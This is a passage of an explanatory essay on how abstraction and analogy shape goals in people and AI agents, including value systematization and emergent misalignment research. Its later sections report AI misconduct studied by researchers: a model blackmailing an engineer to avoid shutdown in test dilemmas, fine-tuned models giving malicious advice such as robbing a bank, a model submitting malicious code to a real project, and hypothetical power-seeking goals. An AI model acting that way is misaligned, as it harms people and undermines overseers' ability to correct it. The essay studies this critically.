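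The models were also poor at choosing how to plan. On the chores, DeepSeek did best when it tried several complete plans and a judge picked the most promising attempt, succeeding 92 percent of the time. It scored 72 percent when it had to choose among four planning methods itself. However, the method with several plans had the advantage of more attempts. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) argues that differences in computing often distort such comparisons, and finds that single agents do better than multi-agent systems when both get the same amount of reasoning. However, it tested questions that take several steps of reasoning, not long tasks.

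Subgoals can help in training too. An agent that gets a reward only at the end of a long task can't easily tell which of its actions were useful. To address this, the training method in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also rewards the agent for reaching milestones. The paper separately reports that adding subgoals while the agent is working raised the success rate of models such as Gemini by about ten percentage points on a set of web tasks.

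A flat agent, one without a separate planner, did just as well in a study from the software company ServiceNow. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 729 office tasks, such as ordering equipment or creating linked business records. A single agent with Claude Opus 4.6 completed 78.7 percent of them at $1.22 per task. With a separate planner, it completed 78.8 percent at $1.41. The planner raised the score of a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 72.7 to 74.8 percent, a difference small enough to be chance, and raised its cost by 43 percent.

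Results varied around these averages. On one of the three software platforms, the planner raised Sonnet's score from 67.6 to 74.4 percent. Of the 24 tasks there that only the version with a planner completed, 13 were hard ones that chained several dependent subtasks. The planner spent much of its effort examining the system before committing to a plan, so it noticed details that the single agent tended to miss, such as a field whose label contradicted its function. On another platform, the planner lowered Opus's score from 80.2 to 76.1 percent.

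Bechard and colleagues conclude that a separate planner mainly makes up for weaknesses in the model, so stronger models should need it less. *The Harness Effect* (2026) reports the opposite. It tested six models on 22 business tasks, using both an ordinary agent loop and the more elaborate Writer Agent Harness, a commercial product. The stronger models gained more from the Writer harness, and all seven cases in which it made results worse involved the three smaller models. But the two harnesses differed in more than planning, and neither study settles what a planner would add to the strongest models available now.

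"Flat" describes only the harness. A model that reasons before it acts can set itself subgoals without any software to hold them. Bechard and colleagues suspect that Opus does this, but they infer it from the scores. To confirm it, researchers would have to find the subgoals inside a model and change them, as Yang and colleagues did with the roles in Llama, then check whether the model's actions changed too.

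## Where do new and more complex goals come from?

An agent can divide a task into subgoals without having chosen the task. The mice in the maze already wanted water, and the office agents already had their instructions. The claim about goals also covers goals that nobody assigned, such as wanting to build a dam with a honeycomb inside it.

The claim could mean that abstraction and analogy let an agent represent a goal it couldn't otherwise have (the *enabling* reading), or that they also move the agent to adopt the goal (the *driving* reading). Nobody could want to run a marathon without some idea of what a marathon is, and the enabling reading requires nothing more than this. But most people who know what a marathon is never want to run one. The driving reading also requires that forming an abstraction at least sometimes creates a new desire.

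### Hume's objection

The philosopher David Hume wrote in 1739 that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", a line Gershman (2025) quotes in *Subjective functions* when discussing how people choose goals. On Hume's view, concepts help people get what they already want but don't give them anything new to want. A hungry traveller who learns the local word for "bakery" gains a subgoal, but the final goal is still to eat. Likewise, someone who sets out to build the honeycombed dam must already have wanted something it would provide, such as flood protection, admiration or the pleasure of finding out whether it works.

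The objection is hard to refute, because one can always name some earlier desire after the fact. How specific that desire was also matters. Hunger leaves only a few goals open, but a desire to do something interesting leaves nearly everything open, so the goal then depends mostly on the person's concepts.

People sometimes acquire new final goals. Gershman mentions the decision to have a baby, which can radically change what a person finds rewarding. But new parents usually knew what a parent was long before their desires changed, so in this case the experience of becoming a parent seems to matter more than the concept of one.

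### Curiosity and progress

Curiosity is the most obvious example of an open-ended desire. Researchers can give a machine a simple form of it by rewarding the machine whenever it sees something it failed to predict. But random static on a television screen is always unpredictable, so the machine may watch it forever.

A reward for *learning progress*, the rate at which the learner is improving, avoids this. Suppose someone practising darts hits the target 95 percent of the time from one metre, the same as last week, and never hits it from ten metres. From three metres they have improved from 30 to 45 percent, so the reward favours practising that throw. Gershman cites experiments in which adults and four-year-olds preferred tasks on which they were improving.

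Gershman's own proposal is that agents choose goals that promise pleasant surprises. In reinforcement learning, the surprise at each step is:

*δ* = reward + *γ* × *V̂*(next state) − *V̂*(present state)

Here *V̂* is the agent's estimate of a state's value, and *γ* is again the discount factor. If one adds up the surprises along a route, discounting the later ones, each estimate cancels with the one in the next step. Only the first estimate is left, so the total is:

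*U* = *V* − *V̂*

*V* is the value the agent would actually get, and *V̂* is now its estimate at the start. Suppose a goal is two steps away and worth 1 on arrival. If *γ* is 0.9, *V* is 0.81. If the agent's estimate is only 0.2, *U* is 0.61 and the goal is attractive. Once the agent has learned the route, its estimate rises to 0.81, *U* falls to zero, and the agent moves on to another goal. An impossible goal has a *V* of zero, so it isn't attractive either. The agent also can't raise *U* by deciding that everything is rewarding, because then no goal's value would exceed its estimate.

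Gershman presents this as a theory that still needs a practical algorithm and tests of how well it predicts people's choices. Even if it is right, it explains only how an agent chooses among goals it can already represent. A darts player, for example, can't choose a game they have never thought of. Abstraction may supply the candidate goals, but the prospect of surprise or progress makes them attractive, as Hume would expect.

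### Can an analogy pass on value?

An analogy might also transfer value from an old goal to a new one. Someone who loves climbing mountains might hear a cave described as a mountain turned inside out, and want to go down it. In structure-mapping terms, "worth doing" would be a candidate inference about the cave. Such a transfer would support the driving reading most directly, although a Humean could answer that the climber wanted adventure all along.

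People can attach value to arbitrary things. Molinaro and Collins (2025), in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, found that abstract, unfamiliar stimuli could act as rewards when people treated them as goals, though people learned less well from them. But these stimuli became valuable because people had made them goals, not because they resembled something people already valued.

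*Where do goals come from?* (Rolf and Asada, 2014) treats goals as abstractions of rewards and values an agent already has. In one scenario, an agent received rewards for visually striking events, unrelated to any particular task, and developed goal-directed reaching. The agent formed this new goal through abstraction, but its motivation to pursue the goal came from the rewards.

In a more ambitious example from the essay *Ah Motiva 2*, someone who had used their voice for speaking concludes that God gave it to them so that they could sing. They begin to see it as an instrument and come to value singing. More generally, a mind might interpret its own abilities as clumsy first attempts at some larger pursuit, and then take up that pursuit.

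In this example, the content of the goal comes from abstraction, which picks out one aspect of the voice and bases a value on it. But the thought of the voice as an instrument motivates only someone who already wants to use their gifts as God intended. Someone without that desire could understand the thought equally well and never sing.

### Things to save from a fire

Goals also affect which abstractions people form. In 1983 the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou published a study of *ad hoc categories*, which people create to serve a goal. For example, children, pets, photo albums and cash have little in common, but they all belong to the category of things to save from a burning house.

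Barsalou found that these categories have better and worse members, just as an apple is a better example of a fruit than an olive. But people associate the members with the category much more weakly in memory than they associate apples with fruit, which suggests that they usually form such categories when they need them. In a 1991 paper, he described how people do this as they plan. For example, someone who wants to swim on a short winter holiday needs the category "warm places with a direct flight", which they would otherwise have no reason to form.

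Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, go further and suggest that an agent's picture of the world and its sense of what is desirable may both arise from its goal. If goals shape concepts in this way, a correlation between abstract concepts and complex goals would be poor evidence that the concepts lead to the goals. A person may, for example, have learned about compound interest because they already wanted to retire early.

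### Is crime a beast or a virus?

Experiments can separate the two directions by changing the concept and seeing what people choose. In 2011, the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky asked people to read about rising crime in an imaginary city and suggest what to do about it. Some read that crime was a beast ravaging the city, and others that it was a virus. In one version of the experiment, 71 percent of those who read "beast" proposed tougher enforcement, such as more police, compared with 54 percent of those who read "virus". The others mostly proposed social reforms, such as better schools. Hardly anyone thought the metaphor had influenced them, and most pointed to the crime statistics, which were the same for both groups.

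Gerard Steen and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect in four experiments, published in 2014. They added a version with no metaphor, asked for people's preferences before as well as after reading, and found no effect of the metaphor. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion about crime had shifted since the original study, so the old materials no longer measured the effect properly. They surveyed opinion again, updated the materials, and found that the metaphors still made a difference.

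The reply is plausible, but an effect that depends on keeping the answer options up to date is probably small, and a successful replication by another group would be more convincing. Even the original result is weak evidence for the driving reading. All the participants presumably wanted less crime, and the metaphor only affected how they proposed to reduce it, which is compatible with Hume's view.

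### How people invent games

Play is a better place to look for new final goals, because people at play often pursue goals that serve no further purpose. Many animals play, but in *Goals, Play, and Cognitive Pragmatism*, Chu considers human play distinctive for the diversity of its goals.

Gershman describes two experiments with four- and five-year-olds from Chu and Schulz (2023), *Not Playing by the Rules*. In one, some pencils on a wall were within easy reach, while others could be reached only by jumping. Most children whom an adult told to fetch a pencil took an easy one, but those invited to play a game preferred to jump. In the other, a spiral of tape and dots led to a box of stickers. Children told to get the stickers all walked straight to the box, while most of those invited to play followed the spiral. Chu and Schulz point out that few children would walk twice as far to the school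 bus for fun. They suggest that the pleasure may come from choosing the difficulty rather than from the difficulty itself.

*In praise of folly* (Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2024) argues that even foolish or unachievable goals are valuable because they structure people's thinking. One example is Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every space in a supermarket car park. Anyone who takes this on has to map the spaces, record which ones are left and perhaps work out when the awkward ones are free. Other people can use the resulting ideas without sharing the goal. On this account, new goals lead to new thinking, which is nearly the reverse of the goal claim.

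To study how people put such goals together, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, asked people to explore a virtual child's bedroom and invent a game for one player. The researchers translated 98 of the games into short programs that can check what a player does and award points. In plain words, a simple one might be:

- The player throws a ball.
- The ball lands in the bin.
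- Each successful throw scores one point.

Changing "in the bin" to "on the desk", or requiring the player to stay on the rug, makes another game. If one ignores which objects are involved, the 98 programs contain 126 different structures. The five most common account for 47.5 percent of all occurrences, while exactly half the structures appear only once. People therefore built their games largely from a few shared abstractions, much as DreamCoder builds programs from its library, but they also added many unusual parts. They also used common sense about objects: they proposed throwing balls and stacking blocks, but not stacking balls.

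Davidson and colleagues then wrote a program that generates new games by altering existing ones and recombining their parts. It keeps those that score well on features it has learned to associate with human games. When 100 people rated a selection of games without knowing which were human, they rated the program's games about as highly as human ones of the same general type. But on a five-point scale, they rated its games of entirely new types about 1.4 points less human-like and one point less fun than the human games. One of these combined throwing golf balls with placing blocks, but the two parts didn't form a coherent game.

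Recombining familiar parts is therefore an easy way to make new goals, but many of them are not worth pursuing. Recombination still matters, because the generator did substantially worse when Davidson and colleagues removed the operation that combines parts of different games.

The study is better evidence about what goals contain than about why people have them. The participants invented games because the researchers asked and paid them to. Davidson and colleagues also acknowledge that a broad goal, such as doing well in school, is hard to write as a program of this kind.

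### Learning to grow a green tree

Researchers can remove an artificial agent's ability to invent goals and leave the rest of the agent unchanged. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) did this with an agent called IMAGINE in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*. IMAGINE acts in a simple simulated playground that contains three objects at a time. It can move about and grasp objects. It can also make animals grow by bringing them food or water, but plants grow only when it brings them water.

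After each attempt, a simulated companion describes what the agent has achieved, in phrases such as "grasp red lion". The agent stores these descriptions as possible goals and learns to judge for itself whether it has met them. It also invents goals:

1. It finds two known goals that differ by one word, such as "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion".
2. It treats the differing words, "grasp" and "grow", as interchangeable.
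3. It finds another known goal that contains one of them, such as "grasp green tree", and swaps the word to get "grow green tree".
4. It attempts the new goal and rewards itself if it judges that it has succeeded.

The companion never mentions growing plants. Before the agent began inventing goals, it treated plants like animals and was as likely to bring food as water when asked to grow one. After it set itself goals such as "grow green tree" and practised them, it brought water more often. In tests on goals that the companion had never described, agents that could invent goals succeeded 76 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for agents that could not. The agents that could not invent goals also explored less.

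The gain depended on which goals the agents invented and how their networks processed the scene. Agents that made up goals from random strings of words did no better on the new goals than agents that invented none. Inventing goals also didn't help agents whose networks processed the whole scene at once instead of object by object. They succeeded 15 percent of the time with invented goals and 17 percent without. Invented goals seem to be useful practice only if the agent can already transfer what it learns from one object to another.

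The word swap is a very shallow analogy because it matches words by their place in a sentence and ignores their meaning, so only about 45 percent of the invented goals were achievable. Some agents tried to grow furniture, which Colas and colleagues compare to a child trying to feed a doll.

Removing one simple form of abstraction narrowed what the agent attempted and what it learned to do, which is strong evidence for the enabling reading. It isn't evidence for the driving reading, because the researchers programmed the agent to pick an invented goal half the time, so it pursued "grow red lamp" as readily as "grow green tree".

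### Agents that choose for themselves

Newer agents use language models, which can produce new goals in ordinary language without a word-swapping rule. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, for example, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) extended a language agent to generate its own tasks.

Other researchers have worked on making harder goals achievable. In Carta, Gaven and colleagues' *HERAKLES* (2025), a language model chooses subgoals that a smaller network has already mastered. As the agent succeeds at a harder goal, the smaller network learns the whole sequence of actions, so the language model can then use that goal as a single step towards a harder one. But the method does not invent new goals, because the goals come from a list prepared in advance.

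A fixed list of goals helps test the driving reading because every agent can represent the same goals and can differ only in which ones it adopts. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, the player picked one of six potions and tried to find its recipe, which had two or four ingredients. The people were offered no extra reward for learning the recipes and didn't know there would be a test at the end.

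People tended to explore the potions gradually and then rehearse the recipes they had found. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B chose easy potions more often than people did and were more likely to repeat the same potion. This gave them better scores than people during the game but worse scores on most of the final test. Gemini 2.5 Pro made choices much closer to people's and got nearly everything right on the test of the six potions. Asking GPT-5 to reason step by step hardly changed which potions it chose.

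These models are well behind today's best, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning effort in the main experiment. Still, all the models had the same menu of goals, and some kept choosing the easy ones even though they could represent harder ones.

Agents without a menu of goals can be more inventive. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave a coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.7 control of a body on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. They ran 13 copies for 30 hours each and assigned no task. One agent laid the ring on a ledge as a basketball hoop and threw cubes at it from below. It also set up ten cubes as bowling pins and used the rock as the ball. In both cases, the agent drew an analogy to a game from its training text, which gave it a goal that nothing on the island required.

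Another agent made a different picture on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions. After making an anchor, it later chose a sailboat as "a nautical companion to the anchor". It seems to have found a new goal through its likeness to an earlier one, although it was already in the habit of making a new picture every session. It was also the only agent that never recorded that a jump could be combined with a move, and it never stood on a raised platform, while eight of the others climbed to the highest point on the island. All 13 agents started from the same position with the same instructions, so what an agent learned to do seems to have affected which goals it took up.

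It is harder to tell why the agents did anything at all. Their instructions described them as curious and easily bored, and they received an automatic message to continue whenever they stopped. Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without the character description, but the model may still have had inclinations from its training. They also compared three Claude models over ten hours, using a language model as the judge. Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as the smaller Haiku 4.5 on each of four signs of play. Better abstraction may have made Opus more inclined to invent goals, but the two models differ in many other ways.

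On balance, the evidence supports the enabling reading. IMAGINE had a built-in drive to pursue whatever goals it had, and abstraction widened their range. The potion game shows that an agent won't necessarily pursue a goal just because it is available. A weaker version of the driving reading may still be true, in which analogies steer an existing desire, such as the desire to make something new, towards one goal instead of another.

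Researchers could test whether an analogy can create a desire by teaching one group of people an analogy between a hobby they love and one they have never tried, and teaching another group the same facts about the new hobby without the analogy. If more people in the first group took up the new hobby and kept at it after the novelty wore off, the claim that analogies can create desires would have much better support than it has now.

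## Do an AI's goals and values spread to new cases by abstraction?

An agent's final goals could also change if it came to see what it already valued in more general terms. The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) calls this *value systematization* and defines it as an agent learning to represent its earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler, broader ones. On this account, abstraction widens the range of things an agent could want, and the agent also comes to want the abstraction itself.

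### From honesty to welfare

Ngo begins with beliefs. Physicists now treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. He thinks values can change in a similar way, and his clearest example is utilitarianism, the view that the right action is whichever produces the most welfare. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people. The change might go like this:

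1. Someone values honesty and kindness, each for its own sake.
2. A dying friend asks how his son is doing, and the son is in prison. Honesty and kindness now call for opposite answers.
3. The person looks for what the two values have in common and notices that both usually make people's lives go better.
4. They conclude that welfare was what mattered all along, and that honesty matters only as a way of promoting it.
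5. From then on, they lie whenever lying does more good.

The first three steps are ordinary abstraction. In the fourth, the abstraction replaces the values it came from. Schemas don't normally replace their source cases; people who compare the general's story with the fire chief's, for example, don't conclude that the fire chief was unimportant.

Ngo describes a trade-off between simplicity and *conservatism*, by which he means preserving one's existing values and goals. Utilitarians care much more about simplicity than most people do, so they accept conclusions that most people reject. In a milder case, a child's desire to win games grows into an adult's desire for large achievements, while people hardly ever systematise their taste in food.

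Simplifying one's values resembles the compression in DreamCoder, but the result can't be checked in the same way. DreamCoder could shorten its programs only if they still gave the right answers, and physicists can check a simpler theory against measurements. Someone who simplifies their values can check the result only against their old values, which they may be about to give up.

### How an AI could acquire goals nobody intended

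Ngo expects early training to give an advanced AI a mixture of values. Some, such as honesty and obedience, would be welcome, while others, such as curiosity or wanting more tools, would be welcome only in some situations. The AI might also learn to value stockpiling resources or merely appearing trustworthy, because people had mistakenly rewarded them. At first, the good values would mostly keep the bad ones in check.

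The danger is that an AI could come to treat several of its goals as cases of a broader one. Curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling could become "gaining power over the world". This systematization could also turn out well, for example if human morality and cooperation with other AIs became "benevolence towards other agents". Ngo worries that the outcome is hard to predict or detect.

Value systematization is a way for an AI's narrow goals to develop into broader ones. This fills a gap in an argument that Ngo made with Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, first published in 2022. They were concerned about *broadly scoped* goals, which apply over long periods, at large scales, across many tasks or in unprecedented situations. Resources, influence and protection from being shut down are useful for almost any such goal, but they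 are of little use to an AI whose only goal is to finish today's spreadsheet.

Training could also narrow an AI's values. If an AI that values acquiring resources is trained further where money is the only resource, it may end up valuing only money. Ngo calls this *value concretization*. He doubts that an AI would simplify its values until it wanted only to fill the universe with some meaningless microscopic shape, since its earlier values would give it reason to resist. He acknowledges that the whole idea is very speculative.

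### Would an agent give up its old values?

One commenter on Ngo's post argued that an agent's broader goals would remain a means to its original ones. For example, an agent that cares only about two people, Alice and Bob, but makes plans that affect whole countries might find it convenient to aim for a stronger economy, which would help everyone. It would still want this only for the sake of Alice and Bob. The commenter suggested that people drift from the original goal to the convenient one because they forget why they adopted the convenient one, and that an ideal agent would not forget.

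Ngo accepts this for an agent that already understands the world perfectly. But real agents don't, and learning a higher-level idea can change their lower-level ones. Before Darwin, people had a vague notion, mixed up with their religious beliefs, that organisms were well fitted to their surroundings. Darwin's theory changed what they meant by fitness. Likewise, someone might want one particular gear in a machine to keep turning. If all the gear's atoms are gradually replaced, it becomes unclear whether it is still the same gear, and it may be simpler to care about whichever gear moves the piston.

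The commenter replied that this person has discovered what they valued all along. That is possible, but it is hard to see how to tell, because the person would behave the same way if they had acquired a new value. Hume's defenders can give the same reply whenever someone appears to acquire a new desire.

Another commenter asked why an agent would need to resolve conflicts between its values. It could follow whichever value felt stronger at the time, as people often do, or it could add exceptions. Chess players start with simple rules about what each piece is worth, and as they improve, their rules become more detailed and full of exceptions, which is nearly the opposite of systematization.

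Ngo answers this kind of objection by arguing that unsystematic values often don't determine what to do when they clash. For example, many people think it is right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley towards one person instead of five, but wrong to push someone in front of it to save the five. They may also think that it makes no moral difference whether one uses a lever or one's hands. One could score each value and add up the scores, but the answer would depend on the exact scores, and clashes are too rare to settle what those should be. Ngo expects highly capable minds to notice and correct parts of their thinking that don't make sense.

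This explains why an agent that wants consistent values would systematise them, but it doesn't show that most agents want consistency enough to sacrifice something they care about. As the first commenter pointed out, the preference for simplicity would have to be stronger than the values it replaces, and having no values would be simplest. People who systematise their values usually do so through deliberate moral philosophy, which is very unlike training a neural network. We therefore need experiments to find out what training does to an AI's goals.

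### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully.

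This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent's skills carry over to a new situation but its goal does not carry over as intended. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" fitted the training levels equally well, just as Gemini's rule about colour numbers fitted every example in an ARC puzzle. The experiment shows that an agent can learn the wrong goal. It does not show that an agent's goals tend to expand, because getting to the end is not a broader goal than getting the coin.

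### From bad code to bad advice

Jan Betley and colleagues found a much broader change in a 2025 experiment. They *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a smaller set of examples. The examples were 6,000 requests for help with code, paired with answers that contained security flaws (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

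*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not arise in control experiments that used secure code or presented the insecure code as educational. Since the same flawed code had a different effect when there was an innocent reason for it, the model seems to have learned something from the code's purpose, such as that the assistant is the kind of character who harms people. That would be an abstraction in the full sense, because it keeps the idea of harm without the programming details.

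Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with wrong advice in eight subjects. After GPT-4o learned to give bad advice about car maintenance, someone asked it for quick ways to make money. Its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

They also produced the effect in a reasoning model by rewarding it for wrong answers during reinforcement learning. A reward is a single number, so it conveys much less than a written example. The researchers took this as a sign that the broad change draws on something already in the model.

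To look for it, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many features that each tend to respond to one kind of text. They compared 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning, picked the 1,000 that looked most promising, and strengthened each one. Ten had an especially strong effect on misalignment. The most powerful, which they named the "toxic persona", normally responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

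Their explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad car advice strengthens a villain character, because this makes the bad advice more likely, and it also brings out the villain's other habits. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in some of the reasoning models' written reasoning.

Later work partly supports this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of internal directions shared by four unrelated kinds of harmful training. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, and adding them to a model with no harmful training raised it to as much as 45.4 percent. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced persona features to web pages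 about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on the same content rewritten as questions and answers did.

### Does the villain appear everywhere?

If fine-tuning had simply given the model an evil character, its answers should be about equally bad on any subject that gives it the opportunity. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that they were not. They took 822 prompts that a malicious assistant could answer harmfully and measured how far each was from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal space:

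distance = 1 − cos(angle between the prompt's vector and the average training vector)

The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more malicious the answers became after fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average correlation between distance and malice was −0.73. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest result, so the relationship is probably weaker for single prompts. Ordinary models that were told to be evil showed no such consistent pattern.

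This looks like the behaviour of the pigeons, which pecked less the further a light's colour was from the one they had learned. It doesn't rule out abstraction, because two prompts can be close together in a language model's internal space for abstract reasons. But format mattered as well as meaning. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, the misalignment fell by about half on average. They also extracted the direction associated with misalignment from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice. The second model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.5 to 15.3 percent, when it should have fallen.

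A few random tokens could have an even larger effect. In four models, adding them to the end of a question moved the average malice score over a range of more than 50 points out of 100. If a person's cruelty depended on the last few syllables they heard, we would hesitate to say that they valued cruelty.

The effect also seemed easy to undo. Wang and colleagues reduced misalignment in a model trained on insecure code to 0.1 percent with about 120 examples of secure code, and to 0.5 percent with a similar amount of good health advice. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that quick recovery in its own experiments was largely due to differences in answer length. When the lengths were matched, models could go back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour. A broad value that had replaced the older ones should be more stable than this.

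### Advice for somebody else's dilemma

Good behaviour can spread too. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests used at Anthropic in which a model faces a fictional dilemma and can act on its own. For example, it learns that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, so it could blackmail the engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of such tests.

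The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant resisted the temptation, but this reduced the rate only to 15 percent. The rate fell to 3 percent when the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, and to about 1 percent with nearly three times as much of this data.

They then tried examples in which a *user* has the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Training on these examples achieved the same 1 percent rate with 1/28 as much data. The model also did best on a broader set of automated audits, where training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate was 19 percent.

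In Gentner's terms, this looks like far transfer. A user who could get ahead by evading oversight and an AI that could avoid a shutdown by blackmail could both achieve their aim by breaking the rules, but the one choosing, the setting and the kind of response all differ. Explaining the reasons seems to have helped Claude retain what the cases shared. Gick and Holyoak's students gained little from being told the principle alone, but Claude had both the reasons and a great many cases.

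Another possible explanation is that the advice strengthened the character the model plays, rather than extending a value to new cases. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one of the tests when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model in an unfamiliar situation behaves like the AIs in science fiction, and they found that training on stories about admirable AIs also helped. A model might also have become better at recognizing that a dilemma is a test. The researchers say they don't fully understand why their methods work, and they did not identify an internal mechanism.

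### Wider values or uneven behaviour?

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, since training on cases like the test had also generalised poorly there. But it suggests that the success of the advice data was unusual and worth studying.

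Lindsey also mentions models that attacked real people's systems. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the model, when asked separately, often said that such an attack would be harmful. The model could apply the right concept, but the concept didn't control what it did.

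Results are better when researchers know exactly which failure they want to fix. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training against ten failures, such as deception. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on larger models. This is useful, but it is closer to near transfer, because the behavior being tested, such as honesty, is the same one the model was trained on.

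None of these experiments shows value systematization. To show it, researchers would have to establish that a model had several separate values, then formed a broader one covering them, and followed the broader one even when that meant violating the others. For instance, a model that used to be honest might begin to lie for the sake of welfare, and stop lying when researchers suppressed its internal representation of welfare. In emergent misalignment, harmful training instead strengthens tendencies that were already in the model and at odds with its usual behaviour. The advice data extended Claude's existing principles to new situations without replacing them with a simpler one.

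The experiments show that abstraction affects how far a behaviour spreads. The purpose of the insecure code mattered more than the code itself, and good conduct spread further when models were taught the reasons for it than when they saw only examples. But the spread is too uneven, and too sensitive to format and stray words, to be good evidence that the models' values have become broader. Ngo's prediction could still come true, because it concerns more capable agents that try to make sense of their own values. For now, this unevenness makes a single grand ambition less likely, but it also makes it hard to give a model good values that hold in every situation.
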